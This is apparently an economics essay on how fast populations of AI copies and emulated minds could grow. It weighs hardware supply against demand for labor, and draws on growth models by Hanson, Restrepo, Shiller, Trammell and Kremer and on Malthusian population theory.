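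Human labor could be the slowest input instead. The economists Jones and Tonetti built a model in which the economy automates both production and research over time. Growth accelerates, but the acceleration is "remarkably slow" because most tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Machines improve quickly at the tasks they do, but output still depends on the "weak links", which are the tasks people still do.

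Binder answers that workers freed from automated tasks could move to the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of workers. He expects AI to learn the remaining tasks by then. His reply works only if most displaced workers can do those tasks. His underlying disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is about how long the last tasks will take to automate, since they model a gradual process and he starts near the end of it.

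The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) makes a more general objection to the AK model, which is that output keeps pace with capital only if returns to capital are exactly constant. If output grows in proportion to K^α, with α even slightly below 1, growth eventually fades, and it fades sooner when α is lower. At 0.95, a thousandfold increase in capital lowers output per unit of capital by only 29 percent, so growth could stay fast for a long time. At 0.7, the same increase lowers it by 87 percent. The main reason α might be below 1 in an automated economy is that machines cannot make more land, ore or sunlight.

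### Construction, materials and law

Slow construction reduces growth less than its length suggests, because a company pays for a factory gradually as it builds it, so the average dollar is tied up for only about half the construction time. In Binder's model, without delays for equipment, four-year construction projects lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 17. This increase includes only the effect of waiting. Building a factory in half the usual time also costs more, and Davidson and Hadshar expect very large penalties for extreme haste.

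Metals should not slow growth much at first, because mining is only about 1 percent of output. Copper is one of the harder metals to supply. Ore now contains about 0.5 percent copper on average, and Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would have to use ore with about 0.15 percent. Below roughly 0.1 percent, the copper is contained in ordinary rock minerals, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminum can replace copper in most electrical equipment, though motors and transformers would be larger.

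Energy is a bigger problem. Building enough capital for a fourfold larger economy would use up most of the world's oil reserves, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about 18, not counting construction delays and consumption. Binder agrees with a reader that four hours of storage is not enough, so the doubling time is probably longer. For an economy that uses today's technology, stops burning fossil fuels, and consumes part of its output, a doubling time of two to three years seems more realistic than one year.

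Governments could slow growth further. Binder thinks regulation would mostly move production elsewhere, because any country that allowed automated industry would become vastly richer within a few years. This is a stronger argument that an industrial explosion would happen than that it would be fast, because few places already have the necessary mix of suppliers, engineers and power. US data centers wait about four years for electricity even though their owners are eager to pay.

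### Robots in 2026

Factories are still far from running without people. Five million industrial robots were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, according to *Press Releases* (2026) from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). The stock grew 9 percent in a year, and at that rate it would double in about eight years. Manufacturers had an average of 152 robots per 10,000 employees. Even South Korea, which had the most, had 1,066, or only about one robot for every nine employees. The United States installed 38,000 robots in 2025, up 11 percent from the year before, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

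Production of humanoid robots, which are more versatile than industrial robot arms, is growing faster but from a much smaller base. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They do not expect this trend to be reliable, because most current humanoids can do little useful work and customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. Manufacturers made about 570,000 industrial robot arms, which do useful work, but production was doubling only every eight years.

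Better AI might close much of this gap without advances in robot hardware. Binder points out that people have used remote-controlled machines for decades to handle radioactive material, build structures underwater and perform surgery. If AI could control such machines as well as a person does, it could automate many physical jobs, though the robots would still have to be built.

Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if humanoids suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast rotation into a slow, strong movement. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and the world currently makes enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used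 any.

Manufacturers can expand quickly under the pressure of war. During the Second World War, the growth rate of US fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year, and building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years. Denain and Rivière conclude that factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Their estimate assumes that people manage the expansion. It doesn't include robots helping to build other robots, which could speed up the expansion after the first few waves of production.

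Ten million humanoid robots working around the clock would put in as many hours as about 44 million full-time workers, or a little over 1 percent of the world's labor force. Making that many robots each year would take around 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. So even after a breakthrough in 2027, people would probably still do most of the physical work of building chip factories and power plants in the early 2030s.

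## Whether demand for labor or supply of hardware sets the number of copies

Even if the supply of chips were unlimited, someone would have to be willing to pay for each new copy. Owners gain by starting another copy as long as its marginal product, the extra output it adds, is worth more than its hosting cost. They stop adding copies when the two are equal, or sooner if hardware runs out.

### The hiring rule

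Extra copies usually add less and less, because owners put copies on the most valuable work first. A simple way to describe this is to let the marginal product of the Nth copy be A × N^(−a). Here A is what the first copy would earn. It rises when copies get better at their work or when people find more for them to do. The exponent a determines how quickly returns diminish. With a hosting cost of c, owners stop adding copies when

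A × N^(−a) = c

which gives

N = (A / c)^(1/a)

Suppose the first copy would earn $1,000 an hour and hosting costs $10 an hour, so A/c is 100. Owners will then run a million copies if a is 1/3, 10,000 if a is 1/2, and 100 if a is 1.

Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the growth rate:

growth of N = (growth of A + rate at which c falls) / a

If A grows 2 percent a year and hosting costs halve every two years (a continuous fall of 34.7 percent a year), the two rates add up to 36.7 percent. Dividing by 1/3 gives a continuous growth rate of 110 percent a year, so the population doubles every seven and a half months. The table shows how much this depends on a.

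| a | Loss of marginal product when copies double | Doubling time of the population | Yearly change in the total hosting bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 2.3 months | 28-fold |
| 1/3 | 21% | 7.6 months | 2.1-fold |
| 1/2 | 29% | 11 months | 1.5-fold |
| 1 | 50% | 23 months | 1.02-fold |
| 2 | 75% | 45 months | 0.85-fold |

If a is below 1, owners respond to cheaper copies by spending more in total. If a is 1/3, the hosting bill doubles every 11 months. At that pace, data centers would take all of world output in about six years, unless the copies made the economy grow much faster. If a is above 1, people soon have as many copies as they want, and further price cuts mostly save them money.

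### How to tell which limit binds

Suppose a is 1/3 and the first copy is still worth $1,000 an hour, but hosting now costs $5. Owners would like to run 8 million copies. If the existing hardware can run only a million, they will bid the price of running a copy up to $10, which is what the millionth copy is worth. The extra $5 goes to whoever controls whatever is scarce, perhaps a memory maker or a company with a data center that already has power. Prices far above the cost of production are therefore a sign that hardware is limiting the population.

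If the hardware could run 20 million copies, its owners would compete for customers instead. Once a company has paid for a chip, it earns more by renting the chip out at any price above running costs than by switching it off, so prices could fall below the full hosting cost. Demand would then limit the number of copies, some chips would sit idle, and companies would stop ordering more.

Hardware is idle for lack of demand only when it has no customer. Low utilization does not show that demand is lacking, because a chip may be serving customers while it waits for data from memory.

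### The market in late 2026

Hardware was clearly short in late 2026. SK Hynix's 80 percent operating margin means that memory priced at $5 cost about $1 to make and sell. Some of this margin may come from market power, since memory makers have few competitors. Chip rental prices are better evidence because many companies rent out chips. Because new chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective annually, the rent on an existing chip should fall by about a quarter each year. Instead, rents rose by about 30 percent in 2026, to about 1.7 times the level that trend implies.

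The hiring rule gives a rough estimate of the shortage. If the price is 1.7 times the hosting cost, people would run 1.7^(1/a) times as many copies if the price fell to cost. That is nearly five times as many if a is 1/3, nearly three times if a is 1/2, and 1.7 times if a is 1. This assumes rents were close to cost at the start of the year. If they were already higher, the shortage is larger.

Spending also suggests that buyers wanted more than they could get. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of this spending was for expected future customers, so it reflects what investors expect copies to earn as well as what they earn now.

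Use inside OpenAI grew even faster. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, gives a figure of $2,400 a day at list prices. At the $7 an hour estimated for the Navier–Stokes agents, $2,400 a day would pay for about 14 agents running around the clock for each researcher.

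A fourfold rise in about a quarter fits a low value of *a*. If the cost of a given level of ability fell by 47 percent over the quarter, in line with the recent trend, the rule with *a* at 1/3 would predict a 3.6-fold rise in spending. But the models also improved, and researchers were still learning how to use them. Researchers do not pay the bill themselves, and OpenAI's own cost is probably well below list price. The figure shows that one kind of worker can find uses for many copies, but not that the last dollar was worth spending.

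The evidence from revenue is more mixed. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Customers may have wanted less than expected, OpenAI may have lost customers to competitors, or it may have kept more of its scarce chips for its own research. Chip rents would help distinguish these explanations, since a general fall in demand should eventually lower rents.

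How long the shortage lasts depends on whether demand grows faster than supply. The world's AI computing power recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If better software also cuts the computing power needed to run a copy of a given ability by 90%, the hardware could support 26 times as many copies after a year. Under the rule, a 13-fold fall in hosting costs raises the number of copies people want by a factor of 13^(1/a). If a is below about 0.8, that factor exceeds 26, and the shortage would get worse even with no improvement in A. If a is higher, supply would catch up, and the planned memory factories could make that happen sooner.

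### Hanson's model of wages and machine labor

Once copies can do people's jobs, the hiring rule also affects human wages. Hanson modeled this in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* in 1998 by adding computers to a standard growth model. In the model, ordinary computers make human workers more productive, while machine intelligences can replace them but are at first too expensive to build. During this period, wages rise along with output per person, and cheaper computers help raise both.

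The change comes when the cost of a machine worker has fallen to the human wage. Investors then build machine workers as long as each one earns more than it costs, and competition keeps human wages equal to that cost. If computer prices halve every two years, wages do too.

In Hanson's example, a 1 percent increase in labor raises output by 0.25 percent, while the same increase in ordinary computers raises it by 0.02 percent and in other capital by 0.5 percent. The human population grows 1.5 percent a year and general technology improves 1 percent a year. Before machines replace workers, the economy grows 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years. Afterwards it grows 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months. The machine population grows about 80 percent a year, which is the economy's growth rate plus the rate at which computer prices fall, and doubles every ten months.

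The same result follows from the hiring rule with a = 0.46 and A growing 2 percent a year. This value of a assumes that investors also build the factories, offices and equipment that the new workers need. If that other capital stayed fixed, a would be 0.73, and the machine population would double every 17 months. Each copy would be worth less because more copies would share the same equipment. How fast robots and factories can multiply therefore affects both the demand for copies and the supply of chips.

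Hanson's model assumes that investors can get new machines instantly and that machines never wear out. In the model, the price of a computer falls on a fixed schedule regardless of demand, so hardware is never scarce. His growth rate for the machine population is therefore best read as the growth rate of demand. That rate is a little lower than the recent growth rate of computing power, but only because he assumed that the cost of a machine worker would halve every two years. The cost of AI has recently fallen far faster than that.

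A more realistic version of the model replaces the sudden change with a gradual one. It ranks jobs by how much better people are at them than computers, and computers first take the jobs where that advantage is smallest. Each computer competes with people for the job it does but makes every other job more valuable, so wages can rise for a long time while automation advances. They eventually fall if there is a limit to how much better people are at any job. The change could still be quick. If computer prices halve every two years and the human advantage is three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as one-quarter of the way up, computers could go from doing 25 percent of job types to 75 percent in four years, with output per person growing 22 percent a year.

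People might also keep some jobs because customers prefer a human. If human-only services keep a weight of 0.05 out of labor's original 0.25, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of 18, and wages again rise with output. People who own a fixed share of the capital could get richer even without such jobs.

Hanson cited a projection, based on historical trends, that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. This has not happened, although machines have begun to do much more of the work his model describes.

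### Restrepo's model of an economy that runs on computing power

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) starts where Hanson's transition ends. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, defined as knowing how to do every valuable kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Restrepo classes some work, such as producing energy and maintaining infrastructure, as a bottleneck, because output cannot keep growing unless this work expands too or becomes extremely valuable. Other work, such as the arts and hospitality, is supplementary, because the economy can keep growing without more of it.

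Restrepo proves that the economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work. It may leave some supplementary work to people, though only where they do it for less than the computing power would cost. If every kind of work is a bottleneck, output eventually becomes

output = value per unit of computing power × (computing power + human skill measured in computing power)

In Restrepo's model, a worker whose job would take 10^15 FLOP/s to reproduce adds as much output as 10^15 FLOP/s of chips, and earns the same. Hanson similarly finds that wages follow the cost of a machine worker, but in Restrepo's model the value of a unit of computing power settles at a constant level, so wages stop growing instead of falling toward zero. Total wages also end up at least as high as before AGI, provided that people and machines do not compete for another scarce resource such as land. Labor's share of income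 still goes to zero because computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not.

In the hiring rule, a constant value per unit of computing power means that a is zero, so the millionth copy is worth as much as the first. Owners will run as many copies as the hardware allows if each is worth more than it costs to host, and none if each is worth less. Hardware therefore sets the number of copies in Restrepo's long run, and output grows as fast as computing power.

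This result depends on Restrepo's assumption that doubling all the work doubles output. Hanson assumes instead that output less than doubles when every input doubles, perhaps partly because the supply of land is fixed. Restrepo also takes the growth of computing power as given and does not ask whether building the chips would be profitable, so his model cannot show that people would want hardware to keep growing.

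The economy is a long way from this state. If a human brain is equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s, eight billion people are equivalent to 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s. The AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 had a combined peak of about 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, so computing power would have to grow more than 250-fold to match human labor by this measure. That would take about six years if computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, and more than ten if it grew 1.7-fold a year. It would take less time if AI needed less computing power than a brain.

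Restrepo's account of the transition gives another way to tell which limit applies. When computing power is scarce, companies know how to automate a job before they have enough chips to make it worthwhile, so they automate gradually, and the value of computing power falls steadily as more becomes available. When chips are plentiful and algorithms are the obstacle, companies automate a job as soon as they learn how. The value of computing power can jump with each advance, and wages can drop suddenly. The economy in 2026 shows signs of both. Chips are scarce, but their rental price has risen because new models can do more valuable work with them.

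### Shiller's forecast of demand and supply

Shiller estimates the demand for labor and the supply of hardware separately. He expects hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050, and concludes that hardware is unlikely to limit their number.

To estimate demand, he considers 17 possible uses. Some are social, such as virtual friends, tutors and robot pets. Others are workers, such as personal assistants, researchers and military drones. The rest have more independent roles, including characters in games and simulated people who live in virtual worlds. For each use, he guesses a range for when a good enough product will appear, how many potential customers there are, how fast they will adopt it, what share of them will ever want one, and how many each will own. He also estimates what fraction of the products will count as minds. A computer then repeatedly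 draws random values from these ranges.

In his worked example, robot pets, he gives a 50 percent chance that nobody will ever develop a good enough product. If someone does, he estimates that 0.25 to 2 percent of potential customers will buy one at first and 10 to 30 percent eventually will, with an average of 1.2 pets each.

To estimate supply, Shiller projects the world's AI computing power in five scenarios. In the moderate one, computing power per dollar doubles three times in eight years and once more in the following five, while chip production grows tenfold by 2032. Total computing power rises 47-fold between 2025 and 2030, or about 2.2-fold a year, then grows more slowly until it levels off at around 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s. The other scenarios range from 10^23 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP/s in 2050. He thinks digital minds will most likely use between 0.001 and 0.1 percent of this computing power.

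The table compares his demand estimates with two supply estimates, both of which use the moderate scenario and a share of 0.01 percent.

| Year | Demand, median | Demand, mean | Demand, high | Supply at 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per mind | Supply at 10^15 FLOP/s per mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 62,000 |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion | 532 million | 745,000 |
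| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 43 billion | 1.7 billion | 2.3 million |
| 2045 | 874 million | 8.0 billion | 63 billion | 2.2 billion | 3.1 million |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion | 2.3 billion | 3.3 million |

Under his "rather optimistic" hardware scenario, with a share of 0.1 percent and the smaller requirement per mind, there would be enough hardware for 508 million minds in 2030 and 284 billion in 2050.

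The supply figures follow from their inputs, but Shiller makes two mistakes elsewhere, neither of which affects the forecasts above. He gives 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s for Meta's large language model Llama-3 405B, but his own method (2 operations × 405 billion parameters × 100 tokens per second) gives 8.1 × 10^13. He also gives 10^12 FLOP/s for a mouse brain in the text and 7 × 10^13 in a table.

Shiller's totals for demand are harder to interpret, because he adds up the medians for all the uses, which does not give the median of total demand. For example, he thinks companies may well prefer tools without a personality or lasting goals, so his median number of virtual employees with minds in 2050 is zero, although the mean is about 1.3 billion. The median total therefore leaves them out. The high column has the opposite problem, because it adds up the 97.5th percentile for every use, as if all of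 them succeeded at once.

The conclusion that hardware will not be the limit depends mostly on the assumption that a small language model is enough, which puts the requirement at 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per mind. If each mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s instead, median demand in 2050 is about 400 times supply. Part of this gap arises because demand is measured in individuals and supply in minds running at the same time. If 1.3 billion individuals were each active 6 hours a week, like Shiller's virtual friends, they would require only 48 million running copies, which is still 15 times the supply. Raising the share of computing power used for digital minds from 0.01 to 0.15 percent would close the gap, and hardware owners would have a reason to do so if customers were willing to pay.

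Shiller's conclusion is plausible for companions and tutors, because people have limited time for friends, and a second or third virtual friend is probably worth much less than the first. Median demand in his forecast doubles only about every six years between 2035 and 2050. Under the hiring rule, if costs halve every two years, growth this slow would require a value of a above 3. Demand could grow much faster for work that does not depend on anyone's free time. Shiller writes that mathematics and biochemistry might absorb "virtually unlimited computational resources". His demand model also omits any copies that independent digital minds might make of themselves.

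### Dividing research among millions of copies

A company that owns a digital mind able to do any remote job could keep renting chips and starting copies as long as each job paid more than it cost to run the copy doing it. Research looks like an especially large source of such jobs, because the number of customers doesn't limit the number of unsolved problems. The supply of hardware, rather than demand for labor, would then limit the number of copies for a very long time.

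In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that research is hard to divide. A second identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second research team adds little if it makes the same discovery as the first. Extra researchers help only if someone can split the work into different tasks, run them at the same time and combine the results. Trammell calls the tools for this "parallelization technology" and argues that the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or these tools.

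Some steps also have to wait for others. A robot factory cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers join the team, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. In AI research, some computations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once but do not make each run finish sooner.

Researchers also can't avoid the problem by trying every possible version of a model. Even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) versions. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

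Most growth models assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, without an upper limit. Trammell's model limits how much adding researchers can speed up progress at any given time, and what happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast that limit rises. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual forecasts of accelerating progress still hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less quickly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing further acceleration.

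Once a field has as many researchers as it can use at once, another copy adds no output, however cheap it is to host. Suppose that limit is 100,000 researchers and better tools double it every year. The useful population in that field will then only double every year, even if hosting costs fall 13-fold.

AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, since copies start out alike and can share code and records of experiments. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. He also thinks AI could speed up research without more copies, for instance if each copy gets better at choosing experiments. But identical copies tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually make AI teams more varied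 than human teams, though current models are much less varied than people.

Copies that do AI research also need computing power for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* models researchers and computing power as only partly able to replace each other. With its assumed values and a fixed amount of computing power, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold. If researchers and computing power start with equal weight, a thousand times as many researchers would speed up progress about tenfold, and a million times as many about 24-fold. In this case, each 1% increase in the number of researchers reduces the contribution of one more researcher by about a%, where a starts at 0.6 and rises toward 1.2. As copies multiply, owners would do better to use some of the chips for experiments.

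All of this depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run shows that up to 10,000 agents can work on one mathematical problem, but it doesn't show whether 1,000 agents would have taken much longer.

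Owners can assign copies to other projects, so a limit on how many copies one project can use does not limit the whole population. Memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents. If each project can use 10,000 agents, employing all of them would take 3,300 to 17,100 projects at the same time. At $7 per agent per hour, each project would have to be worth $70,000 an hour.

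## The Malthusian model applied to copyable minds

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that people raise more children when they earn more than they need to survive, and that the larger population then gets poorer because it shares the same land. Once income per head falls to the subsistence level, the population stays constant, a state economists call a Malthusian equilibrium. Copies can reach a similar state without anyone wanting children, because under the hiring rule owners add copies until the last one earns only its hosting cost.

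### The model in two equations

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, uses a compact version of the model. Let N be the population and A the level of technology. With a fixed amount of land, output per person is

y = A × N^(−b)

The exponent b is land's share of output. Kremer thinks one-third is a generous estimate, and at that value doubling the population lowers income by 21 percent. The equation has the same form as the hiring rule for copies.

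The other half of the model is the response of population to income. Kremer leaves its exact form open, but a simple choice is

growth of N = r × ln(y / y₀)

Here y₀ is the subsistence income and r is the response speed. If r is 0.02 per year, a population with twice the subsistence income grows 1.4 percent a year. A population with an income below y₀ shrinks.

Suppose a region has a million people living at subsistence when a better plough raises output by 20 percent. Income jumps, the population starts to grow, and the extra people gradually use up the gain.

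| Years after the plough | Income above subsistence | Population growth per year | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.36% | 1.00 million |
| 104 | 9.5% | 0.18% | 1.31 million |
| 208 | 4.7% | 0.09% | 1.51 million |
| 312 | 2.3% | 0.05% | 1.61 million |
| Eventually | 0 | 0 | 1.73 million |

The logarithm of y/y₀ halves every 0.69 ÷ (b × r) years, which is 104 years here. The region ends up with 73 percent more people and 73 percent more output, so each person is as poor as before. If r were 20 instead of 0.02, as it might be for minds that multiply by copying, the logarithm would halve every five weeks.

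### Evidence from pre-industrial societies

Galor (2004), in *From Stagnation to Growth*, describes the era before sustained economic growth as one of "Malthusian stagnation". If that is right, regions with better land or technology should have had more people in that era, but not richer ones. Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor tested this in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011) and found that productive land and advanced technology substantially raised population density in the year 1500 but had no statistically significant effect on income per head. The density result is stronger, because income estimates for 1500 cover only about 30 countries, and many of them start from an assumed subsistence minimum, so they would vary little even if real incomes differed.

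Wages are better evidence because employers wrote them down. Gregory Clark's *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (2005) follows the real wages of English building workers from 1209 onward and finds no trend before 1800. Within that period, wages rose steeply after the Black Death, which together with later plagues cut England's population by about half, and fell again as the population recovered. The model predicts this pattern, but the rise was too large for b = 1/3, which implies a gain of only 26 percent when the population halves. Land must have mattered more in medieval England, or something besides the number of people raised wages.

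Kremer adds the feedback loop between people and ideas that Karnofsky's Duplicator would restore. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, the growth rate of a Malthusian population should be proportional to its size. In his data, world population grew by about 0.04 percent a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, 0.07 percent between then and 1600, and 2 percent in the 1960s. Growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people. An earlier paper he cites, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, extrapolated such a pattern to an infinite population on Friday, November 13, 2026, but birth rates fell.

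Kremer also compares regions that lost contact with each other around 10,000 BC, when the ice caps melted and the sea covered the land bridges. By 1500, the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometer, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Technology followed the same order, with Tasmania behind Australia, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. He calculates that chance alone would put five regions in this order once in 120 times. But five regions is a very small sample, and they differed in many ways besides size, including which plants and animals people could domesticate.

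Kremer's population figures also support Malthus less strongly than they support Kremer's own addition. They come mostly from McEvedy and Jones, who, as he notes, seem to have had a Malthusian pattern in mind when they compiled them. In *Sure, I Can Make a Bet* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Clark asks why China had no industrial revolution by the year 1 or 1000 if large populations reliably end stagnation. A partial answer in Kremer's paper is that crowding can make people poor, and poor people may invent less.

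The main criticism of strict Malthusian readings is that real populations were often far from equilibrium. *The big challenges in modeling human and environmental well-being* describes farming populations before about 1800 as fluctuating around a roughly Malthusian level, though climate, migration, disease and war often kept them far from it. A slow response would have this effect. If a gain or loss takes a century to fade by half, one plague per century is enough to keep a population from reaching equilibrium. The response also changed over time. Pfister and Fertig (2020), in *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, measured how strongly German birth and death rates reacted to real wages between 1730 and 1870, when they think the country left the Malthusian pattern behind.

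Decline toward subsistence can also be sudden. *The Invisible Cliff* (Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder, 2014) models farmers who settle empty land. Food is plentiful for a long time, and birth and death rates stay constant. Then shortages appear, and the settlers quickly fall into lasting hardship. The length of the good period depends on how much land there is, how productive it is and how fast people multiply, but not on how strongly hunger affects births and deaths.

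For a new digital mind, idle or reassignable hardware is equivalent to empty land. If there is room for the population to grow 100-fold, people multiplying at 1 percent a year would need about 460 years to fill it, while copies that doubled every day would need less than a week.

### Hanson's argument about uploads

Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to copyable minds in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He assumes that engineers learn to emulate brains before they learn to build AI of human ability. "Upload" is his word for an em. Because a copy does not need raising or training, the population of uploads can grow as fast as factories make new brains and bodies, provided someone pays for them.

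He then imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is deciding whether to let herself be copied. She might agree if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If lawyers' wages are well above that minimum, a copy that starts with no money can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.

Competition can push wages down to the lowest level at which some people will still copy themselves. Suppose hosting a copy costs $10 an hour and contract lawyers earn $100. Ann will copy herself as long as her copies can earn at least $50, Ben as long as his can earn $20, and Carla as long as hers can earn $12. All three copy themselves at first, but as the wage falls Ann stops, then Ben, and Carla continues until it reaches $12. By then nearly all contract lawyers are copies of Carla, and many of the original lawyers have lost their jobs even though there are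 more lawyers than ever. The average lawyer's attitude to copying hardly matters, because a few willing lawyers are enough to drive the wage down, as long as there are too many of them to agree to keep it up.

As the population grows, it therefore fills with capable minds that accept low wages and value life "even when life is hard or short". Hanson also expects them to be relaxed about death. An upload with a recent backup might see the end of one copy as losing a few days' memories, and uploads that think this way can take risks that others refuse. Investors would speed up the selection by looking for such minds to lend to. Among humans, this kind of selection takes many generations because children only partly inherit their parents' values.

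Hanson describes two limits that could stop the explosion. At a values limit, almost no capable upload thinks copies are worth making at the going wage. At a subsistence limit, a lower standard of living would reduce a worker's output so much that the worker could no longer afford even that standard. He expects selection to weaken the values limit, but he does not expect uploads to become as poor as possible. Selection favors the lineages that earn the most over the long term, so uploads who copy themselves wildly for company become numerous for a while and are then outcompeted. Leisure and training survive if they raise earnings enough to cover their cost.

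In this scenario, wages fall but total wealth rises, because a much larger workforce produces more. People who own shares, land or loans to uploads gain from that, while people whose only asset is their ability to work do not. Hanson gives no figures, but he argues that most humans could be better off if they held a broad mix of assets and if uploads reliably repaid their debts.

Several steps in this argument could fail. Hanson mentions that new workers need time to learn each job. He also mentions that a family of copies might make decisions centrally and limit its numbers to recover the cost of training, as a software company limits cheap licenses. A family with a rare skill could keep its wage above subsistence this way until a rival learned the skill. In a passage that Econlib quotes from his later book, *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson explicitly assumes that enough ems are willing to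 copy themselves and that they have not organized to avoid competing. Under those conditions, even the most talented workers lose their wage premium, because anyone can have as many copies of them as of any other worker.

### When income can stay above subsistence

The income equation gives a general condition. Taking logarithms and differentiating,

growth of y = growth of A − b × growth of N

Income therefore rises only while the population grows more slowly than (growth of A) ÷ b, the pace the economy can absorb. If technology improves 2 percent a year and b is one-third, that pace is 6 percent a year, which no human population can match for long. Hanson, quoted on Econlib (2009), similarly argues that modern wages rose because the economy grew faster than anyone could raise and train people.

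Kremer's model explains how humanity escaped the Malthusian trap. Technology improved faster as the population grew, while the rate at which people could have children stayed the same. Eventually technology grew faster than the population could, and incomes rose rapidly. Copying digital minds removes this biological limit, so the population can catch up with technology again.

When the population can keep up, income settles where the two sides balance:

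y / y₀ = e^(pace ÷ r)

Suppose the economy can absorb a population that doubles every 8.3 months, which is a continuous growth rate of 100 percent a year. The table shows what happens at different response speeds.

| Response speed r, per year | Doubling time at twice the subsistence income | Where income settles | Actual doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 65% above subsistence | 8.3 months |
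| 20 | 18 days | 5% above | 8.3 months |
| 200 | 44 hours | 0.5% above | 8.3 months |

Making copying ten times faster, from the second row to the third, changes almost nothing. Hanson made the same point in a 1998 message to an online discussion, *Re: overpopulation - more*. Damien Broderick had objected that the outcome must depend on the technology, since an upload might need an expensive supercomputer, an ordinary PC, or something the size of a grain of sand. Hanson replied that such details determine how much hardware each upload needs, how many there are at first and perhaps how fast they run. Once the possible growth rate is high enough, something else sets the actual rate, and the prediction of subsistence wages stays the same.

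The argument covers income and the population's growth rate, but not the number of minds, which still depends on how much hardware each one needs. It also doesn't cover how fast the economy can grow.

Hardware takes the place of land in this model. When hardware is scarce, its owners collect as rent everything that copies earn beyond their other costs, so a copy that rents its hardware can earn only a subsistence income even while chip owners earn several times what the chips cost to make. Unlike land, hardware can be manufactured, so the population may keep growing as long as factories keep adding to the supply.

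To stay ahead of a population that grows by copying, the economy would have to outgrow it forever. Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, suggested on Econlib that growth could continue without end in virtual reality, because value is not matter. Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, replied that economic growth must eventually fall below feasible population growth, whatever the technology. An economy that doubles every 15 years grows by a factor of about 10^200 in ten thousand years. *Robin's Atoms*, on Bet On It, quotes his calculation that our galaxy has about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living. A virtual world faces the same limit because it also runs on hardware, which its owner could use to run more minds.

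### How copies differ from peasants

A peasant family feeds a child for years before the child does a full day's work. When birth rates are high, a large share of the population is too young to work, which lowers output per person even if land is plentiful. A population of copies has no children to support, and owners don't have to guess what wages will be in fifteen years before making a copy. They can start copies when wages rise and pause them the same day when wages fall, so the number of copies should follow demand closely. Owners will still misjudge how much hardware they need, because it takes years to plan and build.

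Exact copying makes selection much faster. Suppose one mind in a thousand belongs to a lineage that multiplies faster than the rest. If its advantage is 1 percentage point a year, as it might be for a human group with large families, the lineage needs about 690 years to become half the population. If a lineage of copies has an advantage of 10 percentage points a month, it needs less than six years. Marriage and upbringing would also dilute the trait in a human family, whereas a copy starts with exactly the values of the original.

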